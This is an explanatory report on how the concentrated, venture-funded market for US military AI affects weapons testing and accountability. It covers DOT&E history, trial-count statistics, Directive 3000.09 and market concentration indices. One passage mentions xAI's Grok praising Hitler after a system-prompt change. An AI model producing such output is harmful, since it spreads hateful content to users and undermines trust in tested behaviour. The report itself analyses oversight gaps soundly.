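# How the market structure of defense AI suppliers shapes safety testing and accountability

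## How the US military buys weapons and tests them

The US Department of Defense, or the Pentagon (also called the Department of War since September 2025), buys weapons from private companies. A growing share of what it buys is artificial intelligence (AI), such as software that picks out people and vehicles in drone footage, recommends targets, or flies an aircraft without a pilot. The department's 2026 request for autonomous systems was $13.4 billion, in a total budget of about $1 trillion, according to *The Business of Military AI* (Toh and Ayoub, 2026), a study for the Brennan Center for Justice at New York University. Toh and Ayoub also found that the data analytics firm Palantir and the autonomous systems maker Anduril had increased their share of defense revenue faster than most comparable contractors.

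Both companies grew on venture capital, money from funds that take stakes in young firms and hope for a large return within a few years. Their rise has opened a dispute over whether a market of a few fast-growing suppliers will weaken or strengthen the government's ability to test the products it buys and to hold someone responsible when they fail.

### A market with one main buyer

The American market for missiles or combat aircraft is close to a monopsony, a market with a single buyer. A company cannot sell a missile to the public, and it needs the government's permission to sell one abroad. The Pentagon decides what the weapon must do, often pays for its development, and chooses how many to order and when to stop. This gives the Pentagon buyer power, the bargaining strength of a customer the seller cannot easily replace.

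That strength is greatest before the Pentagon signs a contract. Afterwards the winning firm has the designs, the source code, the experienced engineers and often the only production line, and a rival would need years to catch up. This can lead to lock-in, where changing supplier would cost the buyer so much that it stays with a poor one. The Pentagon may also want to keep a weak supplier in business. *Why DIVAD Wouldn't Die* (1984), a detailed but polemical Washington Monthly article about an Army antiaircraft gun, reported that officials in 1981 leaned toward giving Ford the work partly to keep its production lines open.

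The firm that signs a contract with the government is the prime contractor, or prime. It is responsible for the whole system, hires the subcontractors that make the engine, radar or software, and fits the parts together. Five companies have long dominated this role: Lockheed Martin, RTX, Northrop Grumman, General Dynamics and Boeing. The government has to go through the prime for much of what it wants to know about the parts. According to the Pentagon's inspector general, Ford, the prime for the antiaircraft gun, paid its Swedish subcontractor Bofors $16 million less for the cannon than the cost it had given the Army.

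AI firms work both as direct contractors and as suppliers to other companies. Palantir has an Army contract worth up to $10 billion. Applied Intuition, another software company, included OpenAI's model as a component in a proposal it put together for a Pentagon drone-swarm contest.

### From requirement to fielding

A purchase starts with a requirement, a written statement of what the new weapon must do. Companies then build prototypes, sometimes in competition. Two formal decisions follow, both defined in *Title 10* of the U.S. Code. Milestone B approval moves a program into system development and demonstration, and Milestone C approval moves it into production and deployment. The factory first makes a small batch, known as low-rate initial production, which supplies units for testing before the Pentagon commits to the full order. In the last step, fielding, combat units receive the weapon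 along with training and spare parts. Some faster contract routes skip several of these steps.

Weapons go through three kinds of tests alongside the buying process. In developmental testing, engineers check whether the system meets its technical specification, usually under controlled conditions and often at the supplier's own site. In operational testing, ordinary soldiers, sailors or pilots use the system in the field under conditions as close to combat as the testers can arrange. In live-fire testing, testers shoot at a vehicle loaded with its fuel and ammunition to see whether the crew would survive, or fire a new munition at a realistic target to see whether the munition destroys it. The live-fire law covers munitions, as well as vehicles and weapons with features that protect their users. Software that only sorts images is therefore not covered unless the Secretary of Defense decides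 otherwise.

A weapon can do well in developmental testing and still be of little use in war, because its specification may rest on a bad assumption. The Army's antiaircraft gun could not hit an aircraft that swerved. Its program head, Lieutenant General James Maloney, admitted this to Washington Monthly, and one of his aides said the Army had determined that Soviet aircraft would not swerve. Testing the gun against a specification based on that assumption would not have revealed the problem.

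### Why Congress created the test office

The M16 rifles that American soldiers carried in Vietnam often fouled and jammed in combat. The prototype had been reliable, but the Christian Science Monitor recounted in *Inspecting military* that the military's own modifications made the rifle fire too fast. The journalist James Fallows wrote in a 1981 essay, reposted by the history site Bunk, that the soldiers' superiors knew the rifle would fail under test. On this account, the military rather than the supplier made the rifle unreliable, and sent it to war anyway.

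Congress first intervened in 1971, with a law requiring the Pentagon to report operational test results. The deputy secretary of defense then told each service to name a test command independent of its weapons developers, according to the National Academies. But the Pentagon's head of testing still worked under its head of weapons development. *Better Testing to Prevent Shoddy Weapons* (Asman, 1983), a paper for the conservative Heritage Foundation, cited a congressional staffer who likened the department to students who write and grade their own exams.

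The Sergeant York, or DIVAD (for "division air defense"), was an early attempt at an automated antiaircraft gun. Radar would find the aircraft, a computer would aim, and the crew would do little more than pull the trigger. During one test, a gun locked on to the fan of a latrine. In 1980 prototypes from Ford and General Dynamics competed against drones that flew in straight lines. General Dynamics scored 19 hits and Ford nine, none of them on an aircraft drone, but Ford got the contract. A review board approved production in May 1982. The highest-ranking Army official present had previously overseen the gun's development at Ford, and according to Washington Monthly someone had withheld information about the gun's failures from the board. In January 1983 GAO, the audit office of Congress, warned in *The Army Should Confirm Sergeant York Defense Gun's Reliability and Maintainability* that the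 Army had canceled the government's own reliability tests. The contractor and the Army's project manager were jointly directing some of the remaining tests.

On July 14, 1983, the Senate voted 91 to 5 for an amendment by David Pryor of Arkansas that created an independent Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, according to the roll-call archive Voteview. Support for the idea was probably weaker than the margin suggests. The Aviation Week editorial *A Bad Idea for Testing* (1983) complained that Senate leaders had accepted it as a compromise to pass the defense budget before the August recess and save money for the MX missile.

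Staged tests continued after the new office was created. In July 1984 the Army tested the Sergeant York against a helicopter drone, found that the gun's radar could not detect it, and added radar amplifiers to the drone until it could. With four amplifiers in place, the gun hit the drone and the Army declared success. But someone outside the Army now reviewed the result. The acting head of the test office briefed Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger that fall, and Weinberger, who had already lost patience with the program, kept production suspended. He canceled the gun in August 1985.

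Congress added live-fire testing in 1986 after unrealistic survivability tests of the Bradley, an armored troop carrier, according to the watchdog group POGO in *Cuts to DOT&E Weapons Testing Put Troops at Risk*. In 1995 a House committee recommended abolishing the Pentagon's weapons testing office to reduce bureaucracy, but the office survived. Pryor (1995), in *Operational Test and Evaluation*, told the Senate that abolishing it would bring back the old conflict of interest. His Republican ally William Roth, in the same day's Congressional Record (1995), cited former Defense Secretary Dick Cheney's view that independent testing had saved more lives in the 1991 Gulf War than perhaps any other single initiative.

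### What the law requires of it

Under section 139 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code, the President appoints the Director from civilian life with the Senate's consent. The President can remove the Director but must tell Congress why. The Heritage paper had proposed a fixed term. The Director may take a concern to the Secretary of Defense without anyone else's approval. The position was stronger until 1993, because the Director reported personally to the Secretary. PolicyRisk's *Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* reprints the amendment that removed that provision.

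Section 139 gives the Director access to all the records and data "in the Department of Defense" that the work requires. It creates no matching right to data that a company keeps on its own servers, which matters more for software than it did for guns. The Director may advise on developmental testing but may not take responsibility for it, so the office has little control over the tests that suppliers run on their own products.

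The strongest rules are in section 4171 of the U.S. Code. A major weapons program may not go beyond low-rate production until it has completed initial operational testing. Before the testing begins, the Director must approve the test plan and its funding in writing. Afterwards the Director reports on whether the testing was adequate and whether the results confirm that the weapon is effective and suitable for combat. The defense committees of Congress must receive that report, exactly as the Secretary received it, before the Pentagon makes its final decision on full production. The contractor's employees may help conduct the test only in jobs they would also do in war. A computer simulation alone does not count as an operational test.

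Section 4171 does not require the weapon to pass. Once the report has arrived, the Pentagon may order full production of a weapon that the Director has judged ineffective. The rules also apply only to major programs, meaning those above a certain cost and any others that the Director designates. In December 2025, Congress exempted new software programs, and any others that the Secretary designates, from the initial operational test. The exemption is in section 218 of that year's defense act, which PolicyRisk reprints under *Operational Test and Evaluation of Defense Acquisition Programs*. For exempt programs, the services must instead collect test data continuously and give the Director unrestricted access to it. A separate Pentagon directive sets further rules for autonomous weapons, which can select and engage targets without further action by an operator.

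The office needs people to carry out these duties, but in May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a reorganization that removed most of its staff.

### Four meanings of accountability

People who demand accountability for a failed weapon may want different things. They may want disclosure, so that Congress, the troops or the public learn what went wrong. They may want the fault repaired or the weapon withdrawn. They may want compensation, whether a refund from the supplier to the government or a payment to an injured person. Or they may want punishment, so that a firm loses business or individuals lose their jobs or face charges.

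One of these can happen without the others. By 1984 several agencies had disclosed defects in the Sergeant York antiaircraft gun. To correct them, the Army proposed adding $1 billion worth of Stinger antiaircraft missiles to the gun. The inspector general accused Ford of overcharging by $84 million, and the Army disputed the finding. GAO examined how well the gun's warranty protected the government in *Sergeant York* (1986). Washington Monthly recalled that after the Army's Cheyenne helicopter was canceled in 1969, no one was punished and the same people received more money for its successor.

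Disclosure is the issue that the test office's statute addresses most directly. If the annual report to Congress is classified or otherwise restricted, the Director must also send Congress an unrestricted version, but the law does not require anyone to publish that version. The office's website, DOT&E, lists a "publicly releasable" annual report among the office's duties. By July 31, 2026, all the past reports had disappeared from that site, according to a letter from members of Congress that Senator Warren's office (2026) released. The following month, *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026) covered the end of public reporting.

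### What a test needs in order to matter

A test can show that a product is bad without giving the supplier a reason to improve it. Whether it gives the supplier a reason depends on four conditions, which this report compiled itself and which have no official standing.

- The testers have access to the system and its data. Toh and Ayoub question whether the Pentagon has this for many AI systems, because the technology is proprietary.
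- The testers are independent and have enough skill and staff. The Sergeant York's reliability tests fell short when the contractor helped to direct them.
- The results reach the people who decide. The board that approved the Sergeant York in 1982 did not have the record of its failures.
- The buyer is able to refuse the product. When Microsoft produced no effective prototype under an Army headset contract worth up to $22 billion, the Army moved the contract to Anduril.

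### The two arguments

The case that the present market weakens testing and accountability has four premises:

1. A few sellers hold most of the market for military AI; in other words, the market is concentrated.
2. A buyer finds it hard to replace a seller in a concentrated market.
3. A buyer that cannot replace a seller tolerates poor or missing tests.
4. Venture investors want fast growth, and this adds pressure to sell and field systems before anyone has tested them properly.

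The case that the market strengthens them also has four:

1. Large firms can pay for test ranges, simulators and specialist staff that small firms cannot afford.
2. A firm that expects to sell to the Pentagon again and again has a valuable reputation to protect, so it has reason not to deliver something that fails.
3. Officials can supervise a few suppliers more closely than they can supervise many.
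4. New firms loosen the old primes' hold on the Pentagon and give it somewhere else to go.

The premises of the pessimistic case mostly depend on one another. If the Pentagon could switch AI suppliers without much trouble, concentration by itself would do little harm to testing, and only the worry about venture money would remain. In the optimistic case, any one premise could be true while the rest are false. There is also some tension between them, because both a small number of suppliers and the arrival of new ones are counted as advantages. Someone could accept that the market is concentrated and still hold either view. The main disagreement is over whether the Pentagon watches a supplier more closely when it cannot easily drop it, or stops asking it hard questions.

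## What it takes to test an autonomous weapon

The Pentagon can hold a supplier to a standard only if it can tell whether the product meets that standard. This is harder to determine for autonomous weapons than for earlier ones, and testers need more help from the company whose work they are checking.

### Why a missile is easier to test

Engineers testing an ordinary missile can use physics to predict much of what they don't test. If the missile flies well at five miles and at fifteen, it will probably fly well at ten. They can't make the same inference about software that recognizes a tank in a camera image. Its developers trained it on examples instead of writing a rule, and a change in the image that a person would barely notice can alter the result.

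Testers also cannot try every combination of conditions. Suppose ten things affect whether a drone attacks the right vehicle: the time of day, weather, season, terrain, distance, viewing angle, camouflage, vehicle type, radio jamming and the presence of civilians. If each has only three settings, there are 3<sup>10</sup>, or 59,049, combinations. A team running 20 trials a day would need about eight years to try each one once.

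Accuracy can also fall sharply on inputs unlike the training examples. Toh and Ayoub cite a 2024 Bloomberg report on Project Maven, the Pentagon's program for finding objects in drone and satellite footage. Its tools correctly identified a tank about 60 percent of the time in near-perfect conditions and 30 percent in snow, while soldiers managed 84 percent. In a 2021 Air Force test, a target recognition system correctly detected missile threats only 25 percent of the time because the footage came from a different angle than its training material. Image recognition has improved since, so these figures are a poor guide to current accuracy. But testing the Maven tools only in clear weather would have overstated their accuracy in snow by a factor of two.

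The operator also affects the result. Suppose the software proposes a wrong target 10 percent of the time and the operator catches nine out of ten errors. Then one proposal in a hundred leads to a wrong strike. If an operator in a hurry catches only half of the errors, five in a hundred do. People tend to defer to automated recommendations, which is called automation bias. Press investigations cited by Toh and Ayoub found that some Israeli analysts in Gaza accepted an AI system's targets without corroborating them. Testing the software alone would not reveal how often operators fail to catch its errors. It would also not reveal problems between machines. In one Navy exercise, drone boats from one company, running another company's software, were so hard to coordinate that the Navy called a safety stand-down.

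### How many clean trials are enough

If a weapon has the same probability *p* of failing on every use, the chance that it completes *n* independent trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. By convention, testers seek to rule out any failure rate that would make this chance less than 5 percent. Setting the chance equal to 0.05 gives the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate, *p* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup>. This is close to 3/*n* because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

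| Trials, all without failure | Upper bound by the 3/*n* rule | Exact upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30% | 26% |
| 30 | 10% | 9.5% |
| 60 | 5% | 4.9% |
| 300 | 1% | 0.99% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Testers need about 300 trials without a failure to support the claim that a weapon fails less than 1 percent of the time. A weapon with a true failure rate of 1 percent or more would have at most a 5 percent chance of producing that record. If one trial fails, testers need about 473 trials to support the same claim. Ten successful demonstrations are compatible with a weapon that fails one time in four.

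Even a 1 percent error rate may be too high. The Pentagon's Replicator initiative set out to field thousands of cheap drones. If 2,000 of them attacked with that error rate, about 20 would strike the wrong target.

The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. Three hundred flights over one desert range in one week are closer to one trial repeated than to 300 independent trials. If testers spread 300 trials evenly over ten environments, one of which is snow, only 30 take place in snow, enough to support a claim that the failure rate there is under 10 percent. In the Army's 1980 antiaircraft gun contest, every drone flew in a straight line, so more trials of the same kind would not have made the test more like real use.

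Live trials are expensive. If a munition costs $50,000 and destroys itself on impact, 300 trials use $15 million worth of munitions. A large firm can afford that more easily than a start-up, which is an advantage of big suppliers, provided they spend the money on testing.

Simulation is the usual way to reduce the number of live trials. A firm might fly a virtual drone a million times without a failure, and the rule of three would then give an upper bound of three in a million on the failure rate in the simulator. If simulated snow differs from real snow in a way that affects the software, those flights reveal little about how the drone will perform in winter. Testers still need live trials to find out how far they can trust the simulator.

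### What an update does to the evidence

All 300 trials concern one version of the software. If the supplier then retrains the recognition model on new images, the new version may be better on average and still fail where the old one succeeded, so on a strict view testing has to start again. With monthly updates, a tester who insisted on 300 fresh trials each time would run 3,600 a year. Combining trials from different versions does not solve the problem. If the 300 clean trials are split equally among ten versions, only 30 tested the current one. The other 270 count only if the versions behave alike, which is what the testers need to find out.

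Some earlier test results can remain useful after a software change. If engineers change only the radio software and can show that it has no effect on targeting, most of the evidence about targeting still holds. It is harder to show that a change to a neural network has limited effects, because retraining usually adjusts numbers throughout the model. Testers can also replay recorded sensor footage through the old and new versions and look at every scene where the results differ. Replay is cheap and finds many errors, but the footage does not change in response to the software's decisions. If the new version would have steered the drone left, the footage still shows the view from the old course.

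### What testers need from the supplier

Most of these shortcuts depend on things the supplier holds:

- The simulator, with enough documentation to compare it with live trials and add scenarios that the supplier did not think of.
- Training and test data, or at least a detailed description of them. Otherwise testers cannot know which conditions are new to the software, or whether their own test images were among its training examples, which would inflate the score.
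- Logs of what the sensors recorded, what the software detected and how it ranked the possible targets. These can reveal near misses, such as a drone that tracked an ambulance for several seconds before turning to the correct vehicle.
- Interfaces for feeding in test inputs and reading the results automatically, so that not every trial needs a flight.
- Version records showing which software ran in which trial and what has changed since.
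- Failure reports from the supplier's own tests and from other customers. A record of 300 clean trials means little if the supplier left out 20 bad ones.

Testers can still learn a lot without any of this. They can take a few production units to their own range, test them against real vehicles and decoys, jam their radio and GPS signals, and count the hits and misses. To compare a recognition tool with soldiers, they need only images with known contents and the tool's output for each.

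Tests done without the supplier's material can show that a weapon is bad, but they are much weaker at showing that it is good, because testers have only live trials as evidence and often cannot explain the failures they see. A supplier that withholds this material decides, in effect, how closely anyone can check its work. Whether the Pentagon has a legal right to the material depends on the contract.

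### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Pentagon's main rules for autonomous weapons are in Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. Both the original (Department of Defense, 2012) and the revised version (Department of Defense, 2023) aim to minimize the probability and consequences of failures that could lead to unintended engagements, meaning the use of force against people or things that nobody meant to attack.

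The directive counts a weapon as autonomous if it can pick and attack its own targets, even if a supervisor can stop it. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. Such a group could be a particular formation of tanks, but not tanks in general. The directive does not cover cyber capabilities, mines, unarmed drones or systems that are not weapons.

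Most autonomous weapons need the approval of three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. Two of them are the under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The third is the under secretary for research before development and the under secretary for acquisition before fielding. Among other things, they must verify that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and that testing has covered realistic conditions. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from this senior review, as are operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, vehicles or vessels against objects such as incoming missiles, and weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment.

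The test rules cover more weapons than the review does, including semi-autonomous ones, and they apply whatever the contract route and whether or not the Pentagon's test office oversees the program. Each system must go through realistic developmental and operational testing, including analysis of unanticipated behavior. After the initial operational test, changes to the system must also be tested to check that they have not degraded critical safety features. It is unclear how this applies to the software programs that Congress exempted from the initial operational test in December 2025.

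The directive has stricter rules for updates that create a new operating state, which might be a mode such as searching or attacking. The test office can order extra tests of the new state, and a change in how the weapon moves between states may require a new operational test of the whole system. Retraining could fall outside these rules, because it can change which objects the software classifies as tanks without adding a mode. The directive also calls for tests of whether developers can reprogram the algorithms quickly. Quick reprogramming helps them correct a dangerous fault, but each correction makes some earlier test evidence out of date.

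The 2012 directive required testing to "ensure" that systems were robust enough to minimize failures. The 2023 version calls for "sufficient confidence" instead, and Toh and Ayoub criticize it for not specifying how a program should meet that standard. The lack of a numerical threshold is more serious than the change in wording, since the 2023 section on testing still contains the word "ensure" and no finite number of trials can guarantee that a weapon will not fail. The directive assigns an under secretary to oversee the setting of minimum thresholds for risk and reliability. Until someone sets them, one program can accept 30 trials without a failure while another requires 3,000.

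The definition of an unintended engagement also changed, from force "resulting in damage to" unintended people or objects to force "against" them. According to Toh and Ayoub, human rights experts argue that the military could now overlook civilians harmed in strikes on intended targets. The Pentagon called the change a clarification, and the 2023 definition does include "unacceptable levels of collateral damage." Testers need to be told what level is unacceptable before they can count failures.

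### Waivers and borderline cases

The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review for "urgent military need," a term the directive does not define. The waiver clause does not cover the test rules. Since 2025, according to Toh and Ayoub, the Pentagon has had to report waivers to the defense committees of Congress and state which weapons they cover, why they were granted and how long they last.

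Outsiders cannot tell how often the review takes place. In 2019, a Pentagon spokesperson said that no weapon had yet needed one (Breaking Defense, 2023). *Pentagon's 'Replicator' gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy* (Bajak, 2023) reported that a spokeswoman would not say whether any fully autonomous lethal weapon was under formal assessment. The Pentagon was still saying little in 2026, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026).

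Some weapons may avoid the review because of how the military plans to use them. Anduril's Altius drones can carry out a whole mission alone, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator makes the final decision to strike. The directive's exemption for semi-autonomous weapons depends on the intended use, so a weapon might qualify even if its software could work without the operator. In a harder case that Just Security describes, a commander sends a drone swarm against a tank formation, but the tanks scatter before the drones arrive. It is uncertain whether the drones may then hunt for the tanks one by one, so a tester would not know whether to score that as a success or a failure.

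### A revision past its deadline

In June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that. The deadline in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) was September 3. No new version was publicly known by early December, so the 2023 text is probably still in force.

Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) questioned whether 90 days was enough time for analysis and asked how the update would prevent autonomous weapons from attacking American troops. *Defining Autonomy*, an analysis by the think tank CSIS, argued for treating the whole kill chain, from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system. The directive's test rules could then cover software that only recommends targets.

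The memorandum also contains the most recent official instructions on testing military AI. It ordered defense and intelligence officials to submit standard test methods to the White House by early October, though some of these may stay classified. It also calls for an AI test range, if money is available, and requires agencies to ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can materially modify a military AI system without the government's knowledge and approval. If the Pentagon enforces this requirement, testers will at least know when a change has made their results out of date. But it also orders agencies to make the most advanced models available "without delay," which leaves less time for tests.

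A Senate bill would address two other items on the testers' list. The Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft in June 2026 that would write the directive's review process into law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The draft would require weapon systems to record target selection data and logic, and would create a repository of failures, unintended behavior and near misses. The repository would make testers less dependent on what each supplier chose to report.

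### Who does the checking

In 2021 the Defense Innovation Unit, which connects the Pentagon with Silicon Valley, began asking vendors to fill in worksheets on matters such as how they evaluated a system's performance and prevented manipulation of their models. According to Toh and Ayoub, a 2022 review by the unit found that contractors tended to leave out sensitive information and even basic details of how their algorithms worked. The Pentagon lacked "appropriate personnel or tools" to assess compliance and was "dependent on vendors to self-monitor." The unit took the guidelines off its website in 2025, and it is unclear whether anyone still follows them.

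The staff shortage has continued. The Pentagon's Responsible AI Division had filled three of its ten positions by February 2026, according to a GAO audit reported in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026). In April, 29 of the 64 efforts in the department's responsible AI plan were incomplete. Officials acknowledged that weapons and other AI projects did not always closely follow the department's guidelines, according to *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026). The division works on policy and guidance, so its vacancies do not prove that tests of particular weapons were poor.

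Suppliers do some of the government's testing work. Toh and Ayoub report that the Pentagon relied on Scale AI, one of its language model vendors, to develop a framework for testing military uses of such models. Industry leaders have also urged the Pentagon to let "more mature vendors" certify that they have tested their own software sufficiently. The practical argument for this is that a company knows its software best and the government is short of staff. But the government would be trusting the party with the most to lose from a bad result. Toh and Ayoub compare the idea to the self-regulation that aviation authorities allowed Boeing, which experts believe contributed to the design flaws behind two fatal crashes in 2018 and 2019.

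### General-purpose models

The general-purpose models behind chatbots pose a further problem because they have no fixed list of uses. The Pentagon's AI principles, which the directive incorporates, call for "explicit, well-defined uses" and for testing within those uses. In Applied Intuition's proposal for the Pentagon's drone-swarm contest, OpenAI's model would translate voice commands into machine-readable instructions, and a commander can phrase the same order in countless ways. Developers could restrict the model to a short list of commands and test each one thoroughly, but they would lose much of the flexibility that made it attractive.

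In July 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements worth up to $800 million in total with OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google to prototype AI agents. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, objected that testing and risk assessment typically take much longer than these awards had allowed. She accepted that some experimental projects might not need such checks, but argued that the four companies' models would probably fall short of the standards for critical military systems.

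Models have become far more capable since then, so her view of their performance may be out of date, but her point about updates still holds. xAI's model Grok had recently praised Hitler after the company changed its system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model. A developer can change those instructions without retraining the model, and the change can immediately make earlier test results unreliable.

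Anthropic, one of the four suppliers, declined to let the Pentagon use its models in fully autonomous weapons because, its chief executive Dario Amodei said, frontier AI systems (the most advanced models) were "simply not reliable enough." The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* noted that the Pentagon was not publicly known to be using any frontier model in such a weapon.

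## How concentrated the market for military AI is

Whether a few firms dominate military AI depends on which sales count as part of the market. The new AI companies account for a tiny share of all defense contracts, but the Pentagon has only one or two suppliers in some of the narrower markets where these companies compete.

### Measuring concentration

The usual measure of market concentration is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), which is the sum of the squares of each seller's market share. The index is 1 if a single seller has the whole market and 0.01 if a hundred sellers have 1 percent each. Antitrust agencies multiply it by 10,000 to avoid decimals, so 0.25 becomes 2,500.

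Suppose four firms sell drones to the Pentagon, with shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent. The index is

0.4² + 0.3² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.16 + 0.09 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.30.

For *n* sellers, the index is lowest when all are the same size, at 1/*n*, so four equal firms would give 0.25. If the two smallest firms merged, the index would rise to 0.34. US antitrust agencies now generally call a market moderately concentrated when the index is between 0.10 and 0.18, and highly concentrated when it is above 0.18.

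If the firm with 10 percent makes all the underwater drones, a Navy officer who needs one has a single supplier, and the index for that market is 1 instead of 0.30. Antitrust economists therefore define a market by asking whether buyers would switch to something else if the price rose by about 5 percent. A similar question for weapons testing is whether the Pentagon could buy something else if the product failed.

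### All defense contracts

In fiscal year 2025, Lockheed Martin had $76 billion in defense contract revenue and RTX had $35 billion, according to Toh and Ayoub. Anduril had $912 million and Palantir $903 million, so Lockheed took in about 42 times as much as the two newcomers combined.

These figures are enough for a rough ceiling on the index. *Effective Competition and Market Concentration in the Defense Industrial Base* (Hyatt, 2023), a paper for a Naval Postgraduate School symposium, reports that the Pentagon committed about $384 billion to contracts in fiscal 2019. The 2025 total was probably higher, which would make every share smaller. With the 2019 total, Lockheed's share is 20 percent, which adds 0.04 to the index. None of the other firms is larger than RTX, which has at most 9 percent, so the remaining 80 percent of sales adds no more than 0.80 × 0.09, or about 0.07. The index is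 therefore at most about 0.11. Anduril and Palantir together contribute about 0.00001.

But all of defense is too broad to be one market, since a shipyard does not compete with a software company. Hyatt sorted contracts into about 100 categories of products and services, calculated a concentration index for each, and averaged the results, weighted by spending. In most years from 2010 to 2019, the Pentagon's average was just below 0.15, slightly lower than the average for the rest of the federal government. Hyatt concluded that fears about concentration in defense "may be largely overstated."

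This is the best statistical evidence against the pessimistic view, but it is weaker than it appears. Hyatt compared the Pentagon with other agencies, whose suppliers may also be too concentrated. The result largely reversed when he excluded research and development contracts. In five large categories that many agencies buy, the Pentagon's suppliers were more concentrated than other agencies' in almost every year, though only the market for drugs was highly concentrated. Hyatt also used the antitrust agencies' 2010 guidelines, which set the threshold for moderate concentration at 0.15. An average just below 0.15 counts as moderately concentrated under the current standard.

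Firms may not compete for each contract even when the concentration index is low. In Hyatt's data, the Pentagon awarded between 37 and 56 percent of its contract money without competition, compared with 20 to 34 percent at other agencies. When the Pentagon did invite offers, it was less likely than other agencies to receive only one.

The number of firms holding Pentagon contracts fell from about 79,000 in 2010 to 51,000 in 2019, long after the mergers of the 1990s had reduced the number of large prime contractors. Other agencies lost suppliers at a similar rate, so the cause probably lies partly outside defense. We can't infer much about AI from this, because Hyatt's data end in 2019, when Anduril's defense revenue was $27 million.

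### How fast the newcomers are growing

Between 2016 and 2025, Anduril's defense revenue grew by a median of 143 percent a year, the fastest rate among the 100 largest defense contractors. Palantir's grew by 54 percent, the fifth fastest. Toh and Ayoub calculated these medians, which include years when the companies were very small. Since 2019, Anduril's defense revenue has grown by an average of about 80 percent a year. Palantir's has grown by an average of about 34 percent a year since 2011, when it was $15 million. If Anduril kept growing at 80 percent, it would match Lockheed's 2025 defense revenue in seven or eight years, but hardly any company grows that fast once it is large.

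Palantir reported revenue of $2.3 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 96 percent on the year before, and expects about $8.53 billion for the whole year (Gerut, 2026, *Palantir’s revenue rises 96% to $2.3 billion*). The US government, including civilian agencies, paid it $953 million that quarter, more than Palantir's defense revenue for all of fiscal 2025. American businesses paid it $984 million, exceeding the government's total for the first time. This growth outside government weakens the Pentagon's power as a buyer, because Palantir could lose a military contract and still have most of its income.

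Anduril's total revenue in 2025 was $2.2 billion, according to *Anduril tender values the company at $90bn, up from $61bn in May* (Dina, 2026). This is more than twice the defense figure, probably because it includes other customers, such as the Department of Homeland Security, and covers a different 12 months. In May 2026 Anduril raised $5 billion in a round led by the venture capital firms Thrive Capital and Andreessen Horowitz. In July it was discussing another round at a valuation of about $100 billion, close to those of Northrop Grumman and Lockheed Martin, according to *Anduril in talks to raise funding at about $100 billion valuation* (Jeans and Wang, 2026). An October sale of employees' shares valued the company at $90 billion.

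Anduril was valued at about 41 times its 2025 revenue. Palantir, at $430 billion, was worth about 50 times the revenue it expected for 2026. These valuations reflect investors' expectations of future earnings, which may be wrong, so they are poor evidence that either firm dominates the market now.

Investors' cash is a more immediate advantage, since a company with $5 billion can build factories and products before it has an order. Defense start-ups raised $14.6 billion in the first five months of 2026, compared with a record $9.6 billion in all of 2025, according to Tech Times' *Defense Tech Funding Smashes Records* (2026). Anduril's May round alone would be about a third of the 2026 amount.

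### Concentration by segment

Nobody publishes market shares for the separate parts of military AI, but the number of suppliers is often public, and it gives a minimum for the index. The last column below shows how much higher the index would be if, for illustration, the largest supplier had 60 percent of sales and the others split the rest equally.

| Segment | Suppliers | Index with equal shares | Index if the largest has 60% |
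|---|---|---|---|
| Small attack drones, first large order | 11 | 0.09 | 0.38 |
| Autonomy software for drone wingmen, all vendors | 6 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| Autonomy software for drone wingmen, vendors funded in June 2026 | 3 | 0.33 | 0.44 |
| General-purpose AI models, July 2025 agreements | 4 | 0.25 | 0.41 |
| Cloud computing, main Pentagon contract | 4 | 0.25 | 0.41 |
| Drone wingmen, the aircraft | 2 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
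| Data layer of the Army's new command network | 1 | 1 | not applicable |

The last column varies much less than the one before it. Once one firm has most of the sales, the index changes little whether that firm has three small rivals or ten.

New firms have had more success in small drones than in any other segment. For the Pentagon's Drone Dominance program, military operators flew and scored drones from competing companies at Fort Benning, Georgia, in early 2026. The Pentagon invited 25 companies and selected 11, according to Defense Daily's *Drone Dominance Program Selects 11 Finalists For Potential Orders After First Gauntlet*. DroneXL (2026) reported that the 11 were to share orders for 30,000 one-way attack drones worth up to $150 million, or about $5,000 each. Written testimony to the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) described the winning vendors as "mostly new entrants" and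 gave a target of more than 200,000 drones by January 2028. DRONELIFE (2026) also found few major contractors among the winners, though some larger firms were taking part in later phases.

The June announcement of the first order did not name the recipients, so it is unclear how evenly the Pentagon divided the work. The sums are also small, with the full $150 million equal to about a sixth of Anduril's defense revenue for fiscal 2025.

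The Air Force is buying uncrewed jets, called Collaborative Combat Aircraft, to fly alongside piloted fighters. It requested close to $1 billion for fiscal 2027 to start buying them. In June 2026 it gave production contracts to General Atomics and Anduril. With two suppliers, the index cannot be below 0.5. Anduril described itself as the first new entrant to win a fighter program since the 1970s (Smith 2026, *GA-ASI, Anduril Win Air Force CCA Production Contracts*). If so, new companies can enter this part of the market but very rarely do.

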